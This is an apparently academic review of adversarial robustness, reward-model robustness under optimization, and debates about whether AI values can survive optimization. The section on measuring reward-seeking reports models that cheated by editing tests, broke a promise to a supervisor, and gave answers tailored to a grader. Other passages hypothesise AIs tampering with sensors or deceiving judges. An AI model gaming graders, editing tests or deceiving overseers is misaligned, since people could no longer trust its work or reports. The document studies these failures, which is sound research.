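In the task with two normal clouds, a classifier built from the true $\theta$ is both accurate and robust, so enough data solves the problem. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which no classifier is both. One feature equals the label 95% of the time, and an attacker can't reverse it with a small change. Each of the other $d$ features is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean $\eta$ times the label, for a tiny $\eta$. With 10,000 of these weak features and $\eta=0.03$, any one of them is almost useless, but their average identifies the class more than 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts each of them by 0.06 toward the other class makes them all look as if they came from that class. These are non-robust features of the kind Ilyas and colleagues later looked for in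 photographs.

Now consider the inputs on which the reliable feature points to one class and the weak features to the other. Without an attacker, this happens mainly when the reliable feature is wrong, which is 5% of the time, and the weak features give the right answer. Under attack it happens 95% of the time, and the reliable feature gives the right answer. The classifier can't tell which situation it is in. If it is to be 99% accurate on ordinary inputs, it can side with the reliable feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts, since a fifth of 5% already uses up its 1% of errors. Under attack it is then right at most a fifth of 95% of the time, or 19%. In general, a classifier with ordinary error $\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

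$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

where $p$ is the accuracy of the reliable feature. An ordinary accuracy of 96% allows at most 76% robust accuracy, and 95% allows 95%, which a classifier achieves by ignoring the weak features altogether. More data doesn't help, because the conflict is in the distribution itself.

Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real images. Adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, when there were few training examples, but lowered it when the models trained on the full datasets.

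*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in this task doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. In some cases the altered input matches the other class in every feature, so a person who knew the distribution would also assign it to that class. The objection is fair for those cases, but they occur only when the reliable feature was already wrong before the attack. In the other 95% of inputs, the reliable feature is still correct after the attack.

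### Are real image classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real images don't force a choice between accuracy and robustness. They measured the max-norm distance between each image and the nearest image with a different label. In CIFAR-10's training set, the smallest such distance was 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a typical attack may change each value by up to 0.031. For handwritten digits, the smallest distance was 0.737 and the attack limit was 0.1. The classes in two other datasets were also well separated, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images.

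If images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class of the nearest possible image makes no errors under changes smaller than $r$. For example, a cat picture changed by less than $r$ is still within $r$ of a cat picture and more than $r$ from every dog picture. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods and isn't intrinsic to image classification.

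This is weaker evidence than it looks, because examples with thousands of independently varying coordinates are almost always far apart. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features, two random examples from opposite classes typically differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, while the attack needs to change each feature by only 0.06. A finite sample from that task would easily pass the separation test, even though its classes overlap and the tradeoff provably holds. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements concern samples rather than whole distributions. People can recognize slightly altered photographs, which is better evidence that a robust and fairly accurate classifier is possible.

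Even if a robust classifier exists, a learner may have no practical way to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of artificial tasks. In each task, the sign of the last coordinate gives the label, so a linear classifier is perfect on ordinary inputs. The remaining coordinates mark a corner of a high-dimensional cube, and an arbitrary rule assigns each corner a label. If an attacker can flip the sign of the last coordinate, the learner has to rely on the corner, and it can't infer one corner's label from the labels of others. With 100 of these corner coordinates, there are about $10^{30}$ corners to learn.

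Photographs have far more regularity than that, but the networks of Yang and colleagues also generalized poorly under attack. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was about 50 percentage points more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorization, reduced the gap for their most robust network from 43 points to 26. That network's accuracy on attacked test images rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, and its ordinary accuracy stayed about the same.

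### Robustness from unlabeled data

If the problem is too little data, the extra data may not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) observe in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that robustness requires a model to give the same answer for nearby inputs, which can be checked without labels. Their method, robust self-training, trains an ordinary classifier on the labeled examples, uses it to label the unlabeled ones, and then trains a new network on both sets with a form of adversarial training.

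The two normal clouds show why this can work. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, the classifier built from one labeled example is vulnerable to attack but right on more than 99.99% of ordinary inputs. It can label three more examples almost without error, and a classifier built from all four has a robust error of about 0.03%. Carmon and colleagues prove that in this model, the method needs only a constant factor more examples than full labeling does, and no more labels than ordinary accuracy requires. But if only half of the unlabeled data comes from the two classes, the method needs twice as many relevant examples, and so four times as many in total.

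"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" added 500,000 unlabeled images from a larger set of small pictures to the CIFAR-10 training data. The resulting network had an ordinary accuracy of 89.7% and a robust accuracy of 62.5% against changes of up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. The best comparable network without the extra images had an ordinary accuracy of 84.9% and a robust accuracy of 55.4%. Both accuracies rose, so at least part of the apparent tradeoff came from a shortage of data. Ordinary self-training on the same images gave 96.4% ordinary accuracy but no robustness, so the extra data improves robustness only when the training procedure is designed to produce it.

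Carmon and colleagues also used a large set of house-number photographs to test how much the missing labels mattered. Adding 531,000 images without their labels raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found that unlabeled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labeled images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reached a similar conclusion for another mixture of normal distributions.

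### How large a robust model has to be

Robustness may also require a larger model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure a model's smoothness by its Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest change in output per unit of change in the input. A small constant means that no small change can have a large effect. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy training examples in $d$ dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Leaving out factors that depend on the noise and the closeness of the fit, they prove that

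$$L\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. On such data a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so the chance that a given one fits $n$ noisy labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$ for one of them to fit.

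Fitting $n$ training examples of dimension $d$ smoothly takes about $nd$ parameters, compared with about $n$ to fit them at all. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so a smooth fit would take about 150 million parameters if every value counts as a dimension. Real images vary in fewer ways than they have pixels. Roughly allowing for this, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust classifier for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they call this estimate highly speculative. The largest networks anyone had trained robustly for ImageNet at the time had between 100 million and a billion.

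The law gives a minimum size, but a large model isn't guaranteed to be robust. The law also concerns the fit to the training data, and Bubeck and Sellke left open how it relates to robust accuracy on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the two for arbitrary data, but in its main result the minimum Lipschitz constant grows only as $n^{1/d}$. For a million examples in 3,072 dimensions that factor is 1.005, so the result hardly constrains an image classifier. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that if isoperimetry isn't assumed, a parameter count proportional to $n$ may be enough.

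### Why a vote can be more robust than any single rule

A more basic question is whether finite data is always enough. Standard learning theory measures the richness of a class of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. If this number is finite, choosing the rule with the fewest training errors gives good ordinary accuracy once there are enough examples.

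Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that the corresponding method for robust accuracy can fail however many examples it gets. In their construction, the correct label is always +1, and each rule outputs +1 except at a few hidden points near some of the possible inputs. The class of rules has a VC dimension of only 1. One rule in it is perfectly robust on the inputs that actually occur, but a learner can't identify that rule from the training examples. If the learner has to pick a single rule from the class, it can choose one with no hidden points near the training inputs, but that rule is likely to have some near inputs it wasn't trained on.

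The learner can avoid this problem by taking a majority vote of three different rules. No two rules share a hidden point, so at most one of the three is wrong at any point and the majority is always right. The combined classifier isn't one of the original rules, which is what "improperly" in the title means. Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper method works for every class with a finite VC dimension and every set of allowed changes, though the number of examples their guarantee requires could grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

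*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) removed the exponential dependence on the VC dimension. The method draws many random subsamples of the training data, finds a rule with the lowest robust error on each, and takes a majority vote. If the class contains a perfectly robust rule, the vote's robust error is at most proportional to the VC dimension divided by the number of examples. The general guarantee for ordinary accuracy has nearly the same form. This is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' result, because linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions have a VC dimension of about $d$, so the guarantee requires even more examples than their task does.

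Robust learning can still require a lot of computation. Montasser proved that for some classes with VC dimension $D$, any learner of this type needs at least $2^{D+1}-1$ rounds of robust training, however much data it has. For a VC dimension of 10, this means at least 2,047 rounds, while three are enough for ordinary accuracy. Many natural classes need far fewer. All these results assume that each round finds a rule with the lowest possible robust error, which adversarial training of a neural network only approximates. A vote also helps only if the rules make errors on different inputs.

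### Records and limits on CIFAR-10

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen substantially since 2018, along with the amount of training data. In the table, the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Source | Training images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 50,000 labeled | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Carmon and colleagues | The same, plus 500,000 unlabeled | 89.7% | 62.5% |
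| Bartoldson and colleagues | The same 50,000, plus about 300 million synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The last row comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They made the synthetic pictures with image generators, and training took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Data doesn't account for the whole rise, because the networks and training methods also improved between the rows. The attacks used for testing also became stronger. Network size alone accounts for little of the rise at this level. With the same amount of computation, a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images beat an earlier one of 267 million by about one point.

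Progress has since slowed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 186 robust models on RobustBench, a public ranking, in July 2026, and the newest CIFAR-10 entries dated from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reached 75.3% robust accuracy and 93.6% ordinary accuracy, compared with 99.5% ordinary accuracy for the best ordinary classifier.

Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinarily trained networks of the same design. The robust models were less accurate on ordinary images by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. Two of the 186 models beat their ordinary counterparts by 0.4 points, one on CIFAR-10 under a weaker attack and one on ImageNet. After years of work, robust models still normally lose accuracy, though the loss isn't inevitable.

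To estimate where progress levels off, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They fitted the test loss under attack with a formula that, for perfect synthetic images, becomes

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ doesn't. The fit implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting to human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record run. Bartoldson and colleagues put this at 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The estimate extends a curve far beyond the data and assumes the training methods of 2024, and they themselves call for more efficient methods rather than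 more computing power.

Part of the ceiling on robust accuracy comes from the test. Three of the researchers looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Their results imply a human accuracy of about 90%, assuming people would get all the other images right. The researchers judged that 727 of the images no longer showed the labeled object clearly, and some clearly showed a different one. Excluding these 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human figure to 96.5%. Three raters who knew the project provide weak evidence for a human benchmark, but a classifier's errors shouldn't count against it when the attack has erased the labeled object.

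### The price for a reward model

The model that set the CIFAR-10 record used about 6,000 times as many distinct images as the original training set contains. Stiennon and colleagues collected 65,000 comparisons, and 6,000 times that number is 390 million. At one minute each, those comparisons would take 6.5 million hours, or more than 3,000 working years. Nobody knows whether text would require the same multiple. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on how data affects robustness and found general agreement that robust models need more examples, especially in high dimensions. But the experiments typically used images, and most of the proofs concerned simple artificial distributions.

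Self-training could reduce the need for labeled data, since a language model can write as many answers as anyone wants and the current reward model can label them. On images, the first classifier is right about 95% of the time, whereas the reward model for summaries matched people's choices on only about two thirds of pairs of news summaries. If its mistakes were random, more examples could make up for them. In the model with two normal clouds, labels that are right two thirds of the time carry a third of the signal, so about nine times as many examples are needed. But a reward model's mistakes are partly systematic. If it gives answers higher scores for being long, a new model trained on its labels will learn to do the same.

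Adversarial training on images also needs no new labels for the altered images, because the allowed changes are too small to turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog. When an optimizer rewrites an answer, the answer's quality may change, so someone has to judge the new version. Developers can reuse the old judgment only for changes they know don't improve an answer, such as added filler, but an optimizer can make other changes too.

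Making a reward model robust may also reduce its accuracy. Answer length corresponds to the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' task. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data for length, the WebGPT reward model lost most of its advantage over guessing. A developer who selects reward models by test accuracy alone would choose the one that relies on length.

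## Fourth view: a safe system does not need an objective that survives optimization

People who hold the fourth view accept that classifiers and reward models fail under heavy optimization, but they doubt that a safe AI system has to optimize against them so heavily. The view has two main forms, both from 2022. According to one, networks learn complicated concepts well, and trouble comes mostly from searching for the input that best fits a concept. According to the other, an agent's values guide its search for plans, so the search isn't aimed at finding weak points in those values.

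### Learning values as networks learn faces

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival ("x-risk" means existential risk). One step in that argument is that human value is fragile, meaning that omitting a single component could ruin the result. For example, an AI that valued everything people value except variety might repeat one perfect moment forever.

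Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks normal. Yet networks that generate faces don't leave out noses. Almost none of the portraits on a website of computer-generated faces looked obviously wrong to her, though she once saw one made of green goo. A person listing human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. A network trained on many examples makes different errors, which Grace expects to be small.

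Grace also argues that an AI's values needn't match anyone's exactly. People's values differ, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went. If an AI's values fell within that range, letting it decide the future would be no worse, on average, than letting other people decide. Grace expects the gap between AI and human values to shrink with more training data, unless training produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share its trainers' goals. In that case, its real values could be almost anything.

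Grace also doubts that useful AI systems must be maximizers. A robot could tidy a house through a huge number of learned reactions without looking for strange new ways to make it tidier. If maximizers tend to cause damage, buyers have a reason to prefer systems that don't maximize. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree that this could work for easy goals. But a system that reliably achieves something nobody has managed before must find new methods, and they expect many of those to involve gathering resources or manipulating people.

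### The face that scores highest

Critics of the comparison said the test should be the most face-like image possible, not typical generated faces. The website used two networks trained against each other, a generator that turns random numbers into pictures and a discriminator that tries to tell those pictures from photographs. Setting all the random numbers to zero, their most probable value, gives an ordinary face. The critics expected a search for the picture with the highest discriminator score to give something grotesque, much as unrestricted feature visualization does. One person who predicted this admitted they had not tried it.

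Both sides could be right about the pictures because they were describing different uses of a network, but they disagreed about which use better resembles an AI system acting in the world. The critics argued that the point of learning to rate outcomes is to choose highly rated ones. In their example, the most probable essay under a model of human writing might be one word long, or the same word repeated if one corrects for length. Someone who wants an excellent essay needs a reliable measure of quality.

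Grace's defenders replied that she had claimed that learned models of faces leave out nothing important, not that discriminators withstand attack. Many people had not expected models to capture such a complicated concept so fully. The defenders also doubted that safety requires a judge that can withstand any optimizer.

### Sampling good plans instead of the best one

Some defenders suggested that an AI could make plans the way image generators make pictures. A generator that follows a text description can combine a model of what pictures normally look like with a classifier that estimates how well a picture fits the description. Similarly, a planner could combine a model of what plausible plans look like with a classifier that estimates how good a plan is, then sample a plan that is both plausible and good.

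Let $\pi_0(a)$ be the probability that the model proposes plan $a$, and $g(a)$ the probability, according to the judge, that the plan is good. Sampling from the good plans means using

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,g(a)}{G},\qquad G=\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,g(a),$$

where $G$ is the judge's average rating of ordinary plans. Since $g(a)$ is at most 1, no plan becomes more than $1/G$ times as likely as before. This limits the density ratio, just as a quantilizer does. Suppose the average rating is 1%, and one ordinary plan in a trillion is a disaster that the judge rates as certainly good. The planner then picks a disaster once in ten billion tries, whereas a search for the highest score could pick one every time.

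This protection weakens as the task gets harder, and for a hard enough task, safety again depends on the judge's rare errors. Suppose only one ordinary plan in a billion would succeed, and the judge approves only those plans and the disasters. Then about one approved plan in a thousand is a disaster. If the task were so hard that successes were as rare as disasters, half of the approved plans would be disasters.

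Critics of this proposal objected that it gives up quality to stay close to typical examples. Steering works for faces because ordinary collections of pictures are full of them. One critic predicted that if a generator had trained on every kind of picture except faces, a classifier could hardly steer it to a good face. Similarly, a planner that stays close to familiar plans might never find the unfamiliar ones that a very good future requires. Jenner and Treutlein also argue that although Grace's faces show that networks can imitate existing examples, there are no examples of superhuman performance to imitate.

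Designers can give the judge more weight, but a defender of the proposal acknowledged that planners of this type then produce higher-scoring but less realistic plans. The defenders' better answer is to retrain the planner on its own results, so that it gradually learns to propose new kinds of plans, and to improve the judge at the same time. But the limits on the density ratio multiply across rounds, so if each round can make a plan 100 times more likely, two rounds can make it 10,000 times more likely. The proposal then depends on the judge improving quickly enough to keep up.

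### Errors that are small on average

Grace describes the gap between an AI's values and human values as a single distance. Jenner and Treutlein reply that errors can be small in two very different senses. Let $U(s)$ be the true value of an outcome $s$ and $U'(s)$ the AI's version of it, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $s'$ is the best outcome according to $U'$ and $s^*$ is the truly best one, then

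$$U(s')\ \ge\ U'(s')-\varepsilon\ \ge\ U'(s^*)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ U(s^*)-2\varepsilon.$$

Even a perfect maximizer of the wrong values would lose at most $2\varepsilon$. Such errors are harmless when $\varepsilon$ is small, and differences between people's tastes may be of this kind.

Jenner and Treutlein expect a learned objective to be nearly perfect in situations that people understand and completely wrong in some others. For example, an AI system might tamper with its sensors so that everything looks fine. People who can see only the sensor readings would rate this outcome highly, and so would a reward model trained on their ratings. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help. The generated portraits are evidence that errors are small on average, but the inequality requires them to be small everywhere.

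Another critic asked how much harm the rare errors would do. If a face generator produces a monstrous picture once in a million tries, nobody is hurt, and the developers can use the failure to improve the generator. But if a single decision can do unlimited harm, an error rate of one in a million may be too high.

This objection applies both to planners that sample and to planners that maximize. People can tell at a glance whether a picture shows a normal face, but they often can't tell whether a plan has gone well, even afterward. Collecting new labels during training can correct only the errors that people notice.

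### Language models as judges of outcomes

By 2023, supporters of the first form had a more direct example than faces. Earlier writers on AI risk had worried that nobody could write a program that tells good outcomes from bad ones, but language models such as GPT-4 could now usually judge a described outcome as most people would. Supporters concluded that this part of the problem was much easier than expected, because developers could use such a model as the objective for another system.

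Many critics replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and had worried that it wouldn't act on them. This reply overlooks that developers can run a judge and train against it, which makes it more useful than knowledge hidden inside an uncooperative system. But a judge used as a training target has to withstand optimization, and the reward model for summaries did not, even though it was accurate.

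Copying human judgment perfectly might not be enough either, because people can be fooled. When a task is very difficult, making the result look good may be easier than doing the task. One critic concluded that deceiving the judge must be at least as hard as doing the task.

### Values that steer the search

The second form of the view starts from how an agent uses its values. For example, a mother who wants her child to take school seriously could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. A clever child of the second kind would look for anything that earns a high rating, including ways to deceive her, so her judgment would have to be right about every plan the child could think of. The child who cares about working hard isn't looking for mistakes in her judgment, so her judgment can be imperfect.

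On this account, a value is an influence on decisions in certain situations. A person's liking for candy might consist of thousands of small tendencies, such as reaching for candy when they are hungry and see some. The person could lose several of these tendencies and still like candy. Similarly, two students will probably both do well at school even if one cares a little more about grades and the other about learning.

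An agent's values can even fail badly in some situations without ruining its behavior overall. Suppose a man is kind everywhere except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this about himself, he will stay away from the house while he is elsewhere and still kind.

An AI that values diamonds and plans how to make more of them will have flaws in how it judges plans. For example, it might imagine a superintelligence so persuasive that just thinking the plan through convinces the AI to build that superintelligence. But if the AI can predict the effects of its own thinking, it will avoid this line of thought because it expects it to lead to fewer diamonds. It may still overrate a plan by accident, but it has no reason to look for the plan it would overrate most.

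An AI that wants a high rating from a diamond evaluator does have such a reason. The argument about planners that exploit a reward model is about this kind of AI. Supporters of the second form therefore want developers to train agents that don't want to exploit an evaluator, instead of trying to build an evaluator that no agent can exploit.

### Can training instill the right values?

Critics replied that people will only want AI systems that select strongly among plans, however those systems work internally. They argued that some information about what people want has to influence which plans are chosen, and that if this influence is slightly wrong, the system will select for something else. The mother might end up with a child who values difficulty for its own sake, takes harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades.

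The same could happen with diamonds. Trainers might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the AI for making it. Or they might reward it for thinking about making pretty, transparent rocks, and find much later that it is filling the universe with quartz. Such an AI is getting what it values, so it isn't fooling itself. Supporters are right that a value can survive the loss of a few tendencies, but these critics were worried about values directed at the wrong thing.

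The difference between the two kinds of agent is also hard to state exactly. A supporter sketched a planner that thinks of five changes to its current plan, adopts one if it expects more diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no improvement. To critics, this looked like an ordinary search for a high score from an internal evaluator. The supporter answered that training affects which plans an AI thinks of. An AI rewarded for high ratings would think of studying the evaluator, while one rewarded for diamonds would think of better ways to make them. But this answer makes safety depend on what training rewarded, which was the starting point of the critics' objection.

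Another objection is that agents may turn their habits into explicit goals. Suppose the hardworking child moves to an island to live with an indulgent grandmother and has to study alone. The child's old habits depended on classrooms and classmates, so to keep working, the child might adopt "work hard" as a conscious goal and plan how to achieve it. A powerful AI in unfamiliar situations would have a similar reason to summarize its values as a goal, and the summary could be wrong in cases that the habits never covered.

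The argument from values weakens the planner argument, because an agent can plan well without wanting to exploit its own judgment. But training also optimizes the policy, since reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behavior more likely whether or not the policy represents the score. For example, if the reward model gives long answers higher scores, the policy can learn to write them without ever trying to score well.

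The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose one training step multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor $w$ that averages 1, and let $z$ measure some trait of the answers, such as length. The average of $z$ then changes by

$$\mathbb{E}[wz]-\mathbb{E}[z]=\mathrm{Cov}(w,z).$$

This is a simple case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If half of the answers are long, and a step multiplies the probability of long answers by 1.1 and of short ones by 0.9, the share of long answers rises to 55%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect with a policy stored as a table of probabilities. Reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. A trait positively correlated with that quality became more common, although it was never part of the reward, and a negatively correlated trait became less common. Values that form in this way can inherit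 a reward model's errors, even if the agent would never search for those errors.

### Do models learn to aim at the grade?

Whether reinforcement learning produces agents like the first child or the second is partly an empirical question, but it is hard to test because the two behave alike whenever the grader rewards what developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes them by changing what models believe about their graders. The paper defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

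The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, had a language model write thousands of realistic documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In these documents, OpenAI's automated grader prefers one style of code, and another party, such as the users, prefers the opposite. The researchers trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both sets of documents described only the preferences, so the models had no examples of AI behavior to imitate.

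Let $R(G_f,D_{\neg f})$ be how often a model uses style $f$ after learning that the grader $G$ prefers it and the other party $D$ prefers the opposite. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference. The second party is necessary because models that learned only one party's preference tended to treat it as the others' preference too. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks.

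Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. It mostly identified the right party, though the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of four tests. They also tried it on models that the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. For the open model Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

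They then applied the method to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader as training went on, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Its choices between the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

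In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
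|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Late in the run, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would earn a good grade. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives an example from this stage. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

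This is evidence against the hope that reinforcement learning will instill the intended values by default. It doesn't refute the claim that an agent with the right values could do without a robust evaluator, because the late o3 model evidently wasn't such an agent. These tests also didn't show a model searching for inputs that a learned reward model overrates. The models mostly acted on a preference they had read about, which is a much simpler way of pursuing a high grade.

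The results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues say a model may be reward-seeking on some kinds of task and not on others. They also can't rule out that training on the documents changed the models in unintended ways. The method doesn't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal.

Other models provide similar evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes training tasks that are easy to exploit from those that are harder to exploit. Steering the model against its internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that current models' misbehavior, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program, is still somewhat incoherent but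 increasingly resembles an effort to score well.

### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

The usual remedy for a model that has learned a narrow proxy is to train it on more varied tasks, including some where the proxy and the true objective conflict. This may not work against reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward will score well on every task, so training does not push it to change.

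Training on a wider variety of tasks might even make the problem worse. If training covers 100 kinds of task equally, a habit that helps with only one of them can earn reward in only 1% of attempts, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reasoning about reward dominate by the end of training, even when it is rare at the start. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes, and a plot of the variety needed against the starting frequency is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

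Caring about what users want could also help with many kinds of task if the graders reliably rewarded it. Where graders make mistakes, reward-seeking has the advantage, because only a model that aims at the grade can exploit the mistakes.

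## How reward models fail as optimization against them increases

The four views differ first on how much optimization a reward model can withstand. The density-ratio bound allows a reward model's error to grow in proportion to n under best-of-n, but the actual error may be much smaller. Measuring it directly would require people to judge many answers at every level of optimization, which is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a second reward model in place of people.

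### A gold model in place of people

This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and its score was defined as the true objective. A language model wrote pairs of answers to varied instructions, and the answer with the higher gold score counted as preferred. The researchers trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

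The average gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

A score of 0 is the starting policy's average, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores. The coefficient $\alpha$ determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ determines how soon it starts to fall. Both depend on the proxy and the optimization method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted later results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain because it gives an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it probably fails close to the starting policy, but the alternatives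 they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

The gold score peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, and for reinforcement learning it is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, so the peaks are at

$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n}=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\quad R=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}\qquad\qquad d^*_{\text{RL}}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\quad R=\beta\,d^*_{\text{RL}}.$$

For illustration, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-n, the gain peaks at one standard deviation when $d=2$, or 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. The best of 10 already gains 0.83, and the best of 60,000 gains only 0.66. By the formula, the gain would fall to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million answers. For reinforcement learning with $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.24$, the gain peaks at 1.08 at 20 nats, is still about 1 at 40 nats, and disappears only near 150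 nats.

The curves are averages over many questions, and individual questions can look different. One prompt was the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 and −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, which scored 0.95 and 0.55. The gold model also makes errors, since it scored the pothole sentence above the sponge, which a person who knows the riddle would prefer.

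### Larger proxies, more data and a KL penalty

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. Under best-of-n, both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of proxy size. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fit all sizes, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew. Gao and colleagues interpreted the fall in $\beta$ as a smooth improvement in robustness.

More comparisons also led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, though later work sometimes cites the paper for the opposite result, as *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. The benefit came from new information about preferences rather than longer training, since going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, while training once on 8,000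 different ones did.

Weak evidence suggests that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are about equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of training data. If this held generally, we could learn a good deal about a proxy's robustness from its held-out loss. But the evidence covers only proxies of one design trained on one kind of data, and reward models from different developers vary much more.

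A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, since it was better to begin with. But the two policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. This is weak evidence that a more capable policy doesn't exploit a reward model faster, since the comparison covers only two sizes.

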